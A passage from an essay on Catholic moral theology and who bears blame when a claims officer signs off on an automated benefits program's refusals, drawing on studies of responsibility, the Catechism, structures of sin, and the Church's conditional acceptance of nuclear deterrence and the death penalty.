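| 4 (601 people) | Someone else's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

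Participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when her colleague was an AI instead of a person, although she behaved the same way. They also held themselves more responsible in that case. The researchers think this is because participants saw the AI as having less freedom to act than a person, and so saw the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. The stories were invented, and the researchers did not preregister the studies (publish their plan of analysis in advance). The employees in the stories also did not have a queue of 300 cases to work through, which might have made participants blame them less.

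On the Vatican's view of moral agency, the participants were right to think that a program can't be guilty. But the people who built, bought and configured the program are moral agents too, so its share of the blame doesn't automatically belong to whoever works beside it.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when they have little choice. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to respond to each. An AI disabled options it classified as unsafe, so some people had six actions to choose from and others had four, two or only one. Everyone could also reject all the options, but this could not save the drone, and people did it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

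People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, so the drop seems to come from losing any real choice. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not rise to make up the difference. People with only one available action also made the best decisions, because the AI was right in every emergency except the rigged one. An agency could therefore improve its officers' accuracy, while reducing their sense of responsibility, by leaving them only one option.

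Together, the two studies suggest that the claims officer is in a bad position. The less real choice she has, the less responsible she will feel, but outsiders who picture her working with a program may hold her more responsible than if she worked with a colleague. No experiment has yet tested both effects on the same people.

### Ignorance, pressure and guilt

Catholic moral theology distinguishes the wrongness of an act from the guilt of the person who did it. Ending the care of a man who is entitled to it is wrong, whoever signs the letter. The signer's guilt depends on what she knew and how free she was. Paragraph 1735 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, lists ignorance, inadvertence, duress, fear, habit and "other psychological or social factors" among the things that can reduce or remove a person's responsibility for an act. Automation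 bias would often qualify, since people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing it.

Ignorance excuses people fully only when they could not have overcome it. Theologians call such ignorance "invincible", and call ignorance "vincible" if the person could have removed it by making the effort the matter deserved. Under paragraph 1791, people who take little trouble to find out what is true and good are guilty of the evil that results. Invincible ignorance removes the guilt under paragraph 1793, but the act is still an evil. Either way, the applicant has lost his care and the agency still has to restore it.

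Paragraph 1737 adds a test for harm that nobody intended. The harm counts against someone only if they could have foreseen and avoided it. Its example is a drunk driver who kills someone. The driver may be unable to brake in time when a pedestrian steps into the road, but he could have stayed sober or left the car at home. His guilt comes from the earlier choice to drink and drive, which created the conditions for the accident. The same reasoning can apply when one person creates the conditions and another has the accident.

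In The Conversation's *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, the philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby describe a related idea from theologians of the 13th and 14th centuries, including Thomas Aquinas and Duns Scotus. These theologians held that the intellect works out which actions are possible and the will chooses among them. If the intellect finds only one, the person could not have done otherwise and is not responsible. Danks and Kirby apply this to AI designers, and suggest that a self-driving taxi might itself be responsible for behaviour nobody programmed. The Vatican would reject that conclusion, but the medieval idea fits the claims officer quite well. She has two buttons, but if everything on her screen supports refusal and she has no time to look further, her intellect finds only one reasonable choice.

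### The officer, her manager and the vendor

How guilty the officer is depends on why she didn't know that the man needed care. If a faulty data transfer removed his doctor's letter before the file reached her, her ignorance was invincible and she bears no guilt for the refusal. If the letter was in the file and she had an hour to read it but spent the time shopping online, her ignorance was vincible and she is guilty of it. In the common case, which falls between these two, the letter was on page 30 and she didn't reach it in the 96 seconds she had.

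She could not have known that refusing this man was wrong, but she knew that she was refusing people without reading their files and that some of them were probably entitled to care. That knowledge gives her duties she can still carry out, such as asking for more time or reporting the problem to her union or an inspector. If she keeps quiet for fear of losing her job, the fear reduces her guilt. A Cigna doctor's account of being told to speed up or risk dismissal suggests that such fears can be realistic. The tradition might be stricter about her signature, because if the form states that she has reviewed the file, she knows that is false and can't plead ignorance.

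Her manager set the quota of 300 cases a day and could have calculated that it left 96 seconds per case. He could foresee that officers would miss things, and he could have lowered the quota, so the harm meets both conditions in paragraph 1737. If he avoids looking at the time logs so that he can say he didn't know, he is more to blame, because under paragraph 1859 feigned ignorance makes a sin more voluntary. Paragraph 2286 also condemns people who create social conditions that make it practically impossible to act rightly, such as business leaders whose rules encourage fraud. A quota that officers can meet only by signing for files they haven't read is arguably such a rule.

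The manager may also have an excuse. Perhaps the legislature cut his budget because it expected the program to save money, and he warned legislators that the remaining officers could not read the files. In that case much of the guilt passes to the legislators who ignored him, since they knew about the problem and had the freedom to act that he lacked.

The vendor's guilt depends on what it knew and disclosed. A company that told the agency its program was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and that officers would need 20 minutes to catch the errors, let the agency make an informed choice. If the company instead advertised savings that the agency could achieve only if officers barely checked the program's output, it could foresee the result as well as the manager could. A programmer at the company who never learned how the agency would use the software is in much the same position as an officer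 who never received the letter.

Under these rules, the officer is often the easiest person in the chain to excuse, yet only her name is on the letter. A law that treats her signature as proof of responsibility makes her answer for things that, if she is Catholic, her Church would not require her to confess.

A lawyer might fairly object to using guilt as a legal standard, since these rules are meant for examining one's conscience or for a priest hearing a confession, and a court can't see into people's minds. But an inspector can check many of the facts that excuse the officer, such as a missing letter or a high quota. The agency can also compensate the man without first deciding whether anyone sinned.

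### Where responsibility should rest

A religious demand for human oversight can make the problem worse if it also assigns responsibility to the overseer. A proposal by the theologian David Kirchhoffer, director of the Queensland Bioethics Centre at Australian Catholic University, can be read as such a demand. On the day the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said that all AI development and use should have human oversight built in, "especially at key decision points", and that "moral responsibility should rest with these agents" (Arocho Esteves, *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a reminder of ‘moral responsibility’ in AI oversight, expert says*).

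In the benefits office, the key decision point is the claims officer's desk. An agency's lawyer could quote Kirchhoffer's sentence against her almost word for word, arguing that the agency built in oversight at the point of decision and she was the overseer, so she is responsible. Kirchhoffer doesn't mention caseloads in his proposal or make her responsibility depend on whether she had time to read the file.

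Kirchhoffer was probably worried instead about people "giving up their moral responsibility to AI or having it taken from them", which he had just warned of. An officer who says that the computer decided has given hers up, and it is reasonable to answer that she remains responsible. He also spoke of oversight in development as well as use, so "these agents" may include people at the vendor who approve the program for sale. He acknowledged in the same interview that a person without the relevant expertise can't pick up an AI's inaccuracies. He was speaking to a reporter, not drafting a law, and might well agree that the officer needs time and evidence before she can be held responsible.

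Still, his second worry applies to the arrangement he proposes. Some people in the drone experiment were overseers at a key decision point, but the system's design left them only one available action, and declaring such people responsible doesn't give them a choice.

Leo XIV is more careful in his encyclical, writing that responsibility must be "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design and develop a system to those who use it and rely on it for concrete decisions (quoted in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*). He also argues that someone must be able to answer for a decision, and he calls for a chain of responsibility in war. In the benefits office, the vendor would answer for the program's error rate and for what it told the agency, the manager for the quota, the legislature for the formula, and the officer for what she did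 with the time and evidence she had.

Leo also argues that a system is not always just a tool "to be used well", because some systems already contain criteria that contradict human dignity. He says people must therefore examine how systems are designed as well as how they are used. If the program were only a tool, the blame would naturally fall on whoever used it badly, usually the officer. But if its design can itself be unjust, its designers share the blame however she used it.

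### Structures of sin

Theologians have been looking for a way to describe wrongs of this kind. In *AI as Person, Paradigm, and Structure*, Paul Scherz writes that because of AI they have had to move beyond the instrumentalist model, which treats technology as a tool whose moral value depends on its use. One alternative he identifies is to examine how AI is embedded in "structures of sin". He concludes that moral theology is still searching for a replacement model, since no response so far fully meets critics' concerns.

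John Paul II did the most to establish the phrase in Catholic teaching. In his 1987 encyclical *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis*, he used it for arrangements that grow out of individuals' sins and then make further wrongdoing easier. The benefits office could become such an arrangement even if nobody wished the disabled man harm. The legislature wants savings, the vendor sells speed, the manager turns both into a quota, and the officers learn to click through cases without reading the files. New recruits copy them. After a few years the budget depends on nobody reading the files, and an officer who starts reading them looks slow compared with the others.

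This account explains why disciplining one officer would change very little, since her replacement would inherit the same quota and screen. But it also invites the objection that when responsibility is spread across a whole structure, nobody may bear it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the problem of many hands and illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the software and its manufacturer instead of the technicians, so the technicians did not become a crumple zone. But so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say which of them was responsible.

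John Paul II had tried to rule out this use of the idea. In *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia*, a 1984 document on sin and forgiveness, he insisted that institutions and structures do not commit moral acts, and that behind every social sin are the personal sins of people who caused it, profited from it or could have limited it and didn't. One person's guilt of this kind does not reduce another's. The manager is no less responsible for the quota because the vendor also exaggerated what its program could do, whereas Tesla's 33 per cent share of the blame left less for McGee.

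That answers the objection in theory, but the Uber case suggests that the objection still has force in practice. The investigators divided responsibility among the driver, the company, the state and the pedestrian, but only the driver was convicted. When several parties share the blame for a harm, those with lawyers and no visible part in the final act can escape it more easily.

An agency can make this harder by assigning responsibilities before anything goes wrong. It could record who approved the program, who accepted its error rate and who set the quota, and require each to answer for that decision if an applicant appeals. The refusal letter could state, beside the officer's name, how many cases she decided that day and who set her quota.

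## Whether to accept a flawed safeguard when a ban is out of reach

Suppose a Catholic legislator believes no program should be able to end a disabled man's home care, even with an officer's approval. Her bill to ban such programs fails by thirty votes. A second bill would require a claims officer to approve every refusal, and she knows officers will have about 96 seconds for each. If she supports it, a few applicants may keep care they would otherwise have lost, but she may also help the agency present its program as safe.

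### Voting for a less unjust law

Catholic moralists have a standard text for this kind of problem, though it concerns abortion. In paragraph 73 of *Evangelium vitae* (1995), Pope John Paul II considers a legislator who cannot repeal a permissive abortion law but whose vote could replace it with a stricter one. He concludes that she may "licitly support proposals aimed at limiting the harm", provided that her absolute personal opposition to abortion is well known.

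In *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law*, Angel Rodríguez Luño, a moral theologian at a pontifical university, argues that the legislator wills only the removal of the unjust provisions she is able to remove. He denies that she is choosing a lesser evil, because on the Catholic view nobody may will an evil, however small. He places responsibility for the remaining provisions on the people who stopped her from removing them.

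He borrows an example from the philosopher John Finnis. A bill that allows abortion until the sixteenth week restricts abortion if the current limit is twenty-four weeks, but permits it if abortion is currently illegal. Voting for the bill is therefore a different act in each case, even if the wording is identical. A clause requiring an officer's approval likewise restricts an agency whose program already refuses people without human review, but it is part of the permission in a bill that lets the agency install its first program.

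The table applies Rodríguez Luño's three scenarios to the benefits office.

| Before the vote | May an opponent of abortion propose the law? | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| A permissive law is in force, and legislators could repeal its worst parts | Yes | The program refuses claims alone, and a bill takes that power away |
| A permissive law is in force, and legislators could pass a new, stricter one | Yes, if it gives the most protection possible, a simple repeal could not achieve as much, and its supporters do what they can to stop people reading it as approval | The program refuses claims alone, and a bill sets new terms for its use, including an officer's review |
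| Abortion is illegal, but a very permissive law will soon pass | No, because the proposer would be responsible for making the present law worse | The agency has no program, and a bill allows one if an officer reviews each refusal |

In the last scenario, he thinks the legislator should try to improve the other side's bill and then vote against it. By that standard, she could ask for more time per file but should still oppose a plan that the agency has resubmitted with an officer added to win over the protesters. He also thinks she must abstain if the permissive law will fall without her support.

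These rules apply to laws that gravely violate fundamental rights. The Vatican asks only for caution in delegating social and economic judgments, so a legislator who thinks the benefits program is unwise or often unfair can probably bargain over it as she would over any other bill. The rules fit lethal weapons better, since Leo XIV calls it impermissible to entrust lethal decisions to machines. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, so a treaty requiring human control would restrict what armies may do, and a diplomat who wants a full ban could support it. A national law that authorised a new weapon on condition that a lieutenant confirm its targets would be much harder to support.

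### Cooperation and scandal

John Paul II sets out the broader principles in paragraph 74. A person cooperates formally in evil by taking a direct part in an act against innocent life or by sharing the wrongdoer's intention, and formal cooperation is never permissible. Theologians distinguish it from material cooperation, in which someone contributes without sharing the intention. Material cooperation can be permissible, depending on how closely the contribution is tied to the wrong and how serious the person's reason for contributing is.

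If the program is unjust, a legislator who backs the officer's review to get the program past the disability groups shares in the agency's purpose. A legislator who backs the review to rescue some applicants does not, but she still has to weigh the refusals that officers would correct against how much the review helps the program. Officers may not correct many, since they have 96 seconds per case.

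Part of that help is what Catholics call scandal, which in moral theology means behaviour that leads other people to do wrong or to think a wrong acceptable. John Paul II warns that even harmless or useful actions under an unjust law may "weaken the necessary opposition" to it and gradually lead to "further capitulation". This is close to Ben Green's claim that oversight policies legitimise flawed algorithms. A Catholic ethicist therefore can't dismiss the fig-leaf charge as a secular complaint, because her own tradition contains a version of it.

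Italian Catholics faced this charge in 1981, as Rodríguez Luño recounts. The Radical Party wanted a referendum to loosen the country's abortion law. The Pro-Life Movement proposed two others, one allowing abortion only to save the mother's life and the other also allowing it for grave risks to her physical health. The Constitutional Court admitted only the less strict of the two. Raniero La Valle, a senator elected on the Communist list, objected that voters now had to choose between kinds of abortion, one of which might be called "Catholic abortion". The journal *La Civiltà Cattolica* answered that the movement's supporters had not freely chosen their proposal; the court had indeed rejected the stricter one. Voters rejected both the Radical proposal and the movement's, so it remains unknown whether a win for the movement would have made abortion more respectable.

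The legislator who lost by thirty votes has the same defence, because she proposed the ban first and can say so whenever she defends the review. A bishop lacks that defence if he praises human oversight and leaves his objection to the program for a footnote. Rodríguez Luño thinks the danger is real, and warns that a stricter law offered in a spirit of compromise would produce "Catholic abortion".

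He also wants the law to express the objection by making the practice illegal in general, with only narrow exceptions. An oversight law could likewise ban the use of programs to refuse care, with an exception that lasts only while officers meet certain conditions. The office's work might at first be the same as under an ordinary oversight law, but the agency would have to justify keeping its exception, instead of critics having to justify a ban.

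### Nuclear deterrence

The Catholic Church has at least twice accepted a practice conditionally and later rejected it. One such practice was nuclear deterrence, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons to discourage an attack. In June 1982, Pope John Paul II told the United Nations in his *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" in the conditions of the time, as a step towards progressive disarmament. He added that nobody should be satisfied with "this minimum".

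The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted the pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* on 3 May 1983, by 238 votes to 9. The bishops accepted deterrence only as an interim policy, only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, and only as a step towards disarmament. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes an earlier statement by bishops that if hope for negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to move to "uncompromising condemnation" of both the use and possession of nuclear weapons.

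In November 2017 Pope Francis condemned the threat of using nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession". Scholars disagree about whether this broke with John Paul II's conditional acceptance of nuclear deterrence. Gerard Powers (2018), in *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next*, argues that Francis kept John Paul II's conditions but judged that they were no longer met, because the nuclear powers had stopped making progress on disarmament and begun expensive modernisation programmes. A Vatican diplomat had reached much the same conclusion in 2010. The historian Aaron Bateman (2019), in *The Vatican’s Nuclear Diplomacy from the Cold War to the Present*, writes that Francis broke completely with John Paul II, who had himself broken with more than three decades of Vatican policy.

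Powers thinks the conditions prepared the way for the rejection because they supplied the test that deterrence later failed. It is harder to show that they restrained anyone in the meantime. Bateman describes how Ronald Reagan's administration sought papal support for missile defence and lobbied the Vatican not to publish a scientific report on it. Governments clearly cared about the Vatican's opinion, but that doesn't prove they built fewer weapons because of it. The largest cuts came as the Cold War ended, and its end is a more obvious explanation for them.

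Some bishops came close to concluding that the conditions had served as an excuse. In Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), 75 bishops judged that the conditions of 1983 were not being met and that deterrence had become a permanent institution. They called deterrence "the excuse and justification" for keeping and developing nuclear weapons. They did not blame their own letter, but they admitted having "grudgingly" given the policy moral approval. A lenient text can also hinder a stricter one. Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) reports that Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans wanted his colleagues to replace their draft letter with John Paul II's statements.

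Both readings are partly true. The conditions eventually gave the Church grounds for condemning deterrence, but the condemnation came 35 years after the acceptance and 19 years after the 75 bishops had found the conditions unmet. Nobody had set a deadline or specified how much disarmament would count as progress.

Condemnation hasn't obviously worked better. The Jesuit magazine America (2026) quotes an archbishop who thinks Francis and Leo were "wise to sound the alarm, but no one's listening". Bateman predicted that condemning possession would alienate the nuclear powers and reduce the Vatican's influence. Others, including Michael Desch, doubt that the condemnation was right. Desch credits deterrence with helping to prevent a third world war.

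The problem of second-best choices also remained after the condemnation. In an article for the Kroc Institute (2025), Powers argues that Catholics still need an interim ethic because disarmament is a long way off. He cites Cardinal Robert McElroy, who would ask whether every decision about modernisation, targeting or deployment materially advances the goal of limiting and ultimately eliminating nuclear weapons. Someone who wanted a ban on the benefits program could similarly ask whether each contract renewal helps to limit and ultimately end its use.

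### The death penalty

The other practice was execution. The 1997 edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* allowed it only if there was no other practicable way to defend human lives against an aggressor, and described such cases as "very rare, if not practically non-existent". In 2018 Francis changed the text to call the death penalty "inadmissible" because it attacks the dignity of the person.

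The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018) presents the change in teaching on the death penalty as a development that does not contradict earlier teaching. It cites a clearer awareness of human dignity, a new understanding of punishment, and prisons that can protect the public without executions. Some Catholic scholars, including the philosopher Edward Feser, reply that the Church had always taught that execution could be legitimate and cannot now reverse itself.

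The 1997 conditions depended on whether a government could protect people in some other way. They were a weak restraint, because a governor who wanted an execution could claim that his prisoner was the rare exception, and the catechism gave nobody the job of checking. They worked better as preparation for the 2018 rejection of the death penalty, because each decade of secure prisons made the exception harder to believe in. The Congregation still mentions prisons, but the 2018 wording applies "no matter how serious the crime", so a prison's failure would not bring the exception back. Opponents of delegation could similarly shift from arguing that reviewers fail to arguing that delegation is wrong even when reviewers succeed. They would need a reason as strong as the appeal to dignity, and the Vatican hasn't offered one for most benefits decisions.

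### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Leo himself compared AI with nuclear weapons when he presented his encyclical on 25 May. He said that the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament and that AI must "in a similar sense" be disarmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). In the same speech, published by the Vatican (2026), he spoke of algorithms that can block access to healthcare and employment because of prejudiced data. But he was comparing goals, and neither he nor Powers nor Bateman compared the Church's old conditional acceptance of deterrence with rules about human oversight. The parallel between deterrence and oversight is therefore only an illustration, and it is misleading in several ways.

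Governments keep nuclear weapons hoping never to fire them, but an agency buys a program to use it every day. People who tolerated deterrence accepted a risk of catastrophe, while those who tolerate weak oversight accept a steady number of wrongful refusals, which they might be able to count.

An automated claims program may become harder to give up over time if the agency stops hiring experienced claims officers, whereas better prisons made it easier to give up executions. After 35 years of interim oversight, the agency might employ nobody who could decide a claim without the software. That is a reason to set a much shorter interim period than the Church allowed for deterrence.

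The most important difference is that recent popes have wanted nuclear weapons and executions to disappear, but want human judgment to remain even after a ban on delegation. A religious body that asks for a human decision therefore makes a concession only when it accepts a rule too weak to secure that decision.

### Second-best laws in other traditions

In *The Guide of the Perplexed*, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides argued that God permitted animal sacrifice, though it fell short of the ideal, because the Israelites could not have given up a familiar form of worship all at once. He saw the law's restriction of sacrifice to one place and one group of priests as a way of weaning people off it. On this model, a good interim rule reduces the practice it permits. An oversight law that let an agency expand its program every year would fail that test, however many officers the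 agency hired.

Muslim jurists have a maxim, included in the Ottoman Empire's nineteenth-century civil code, that people facing two evils should choose the lesser. A jurist who relied on it might propose a limited program with an officer's review to head off a worse law. Rodríguez Luño rejects that reasoning and forbids such a proposal. The jurist would also need to be fairly sure that the worse law was coming, since an agency can always threaten one.

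Protestants have no single authority to settle such questions, so when Christianity Today's *Now Is the Time to Think About Nuclear Weapons* (2020) asked where Protestants should stand after Francis condemned deterrence, it was inviting them to work out an answer themselves. An older Protestant dispute is closer to the one about oversight. Many British opponents of the slave trade were Quakers or evangelical Anglicans. When Parliament limited the number of captives a ship could carry in 1788, some opponents feared that regulating the trade would make it look legitimate. Thousands of people crossed the Atlantic in chains under the regulated trade before Parliament abolished it in 1807. Regulation didn't prevent abolition, but that doesn't prove it helped.

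### Does asking for oversight help or hurt a ban?

Some campaigners against autonomous weapons regard the demand for human control as support for their cause. Human Rights Watch welcomed Leo's encyclical as building on years of papal appeals to regulate "killer robots". A ban needs a reason that people already accept, and the belief that a human must decide who dies is an obvious candidate. Powers describes the Holy See as a "norm entrepreneur" on nuclear weapons, meaning that it promotes a moral standard before powerful governments accept it. The Holy See joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty's strategy was copied from the landmine treaty, in which willing states went ahead without the others. Powers concedes that the treaty's influence is in doubt because nuclear-armed states oppose it.

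Jeffrey Bishop, a philosopher and physician at Saint Louis University, is more suspicious of halfway measures. In Charles Camosy's interview *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons* (2026), Bishop urged the Church to lead the call for a global ban on autonomous weapons. He argued that people who promise to use a power only in a limited way often go further, and that having a tool makes people want to use it. His example was American presidents of both parties, who try to keep whatever exceptional powers Congress has granted them. Bishop was not discussing oversight rules, but his argument applies to them, because an army that owns a weapon requiring a lieutenant's approval may need only a software update to remove that requirement.

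Who is right depends partly on which ban the campaigners want. If they want to stop systems from deciding alone, their ban rests on the oversight norm, so spreading the norm should help them. The norm may hurt campaigners who want to ban police facial recognition or risk scores in sentencing altogether, because a law requiring an officer's or a judge's approval lets their opponents argue that a human already makes the final decision.

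The Geneva talks of November 2026 left states with a mandate to draft an instrument that may not be binding, so supporters of a weapons ban will probably have to decide what to accept in the meantime. The experience with deterrence suggests that any interim rule should specify how it ends. The legislator could propose such a rule for the benefits office, under which the agency's permission to use the program for refusals would lapse after three years unless legislators voted to renew it. Before that vote, an outside inspector would plant errors among the recommendations and publish the share that officers caught. If the officers missed most of them, the agency would lose the program unless a majority openly voted to keep it. Colleagues who opposed her ban because they trusted the officers would find it awkward to oppose the test.
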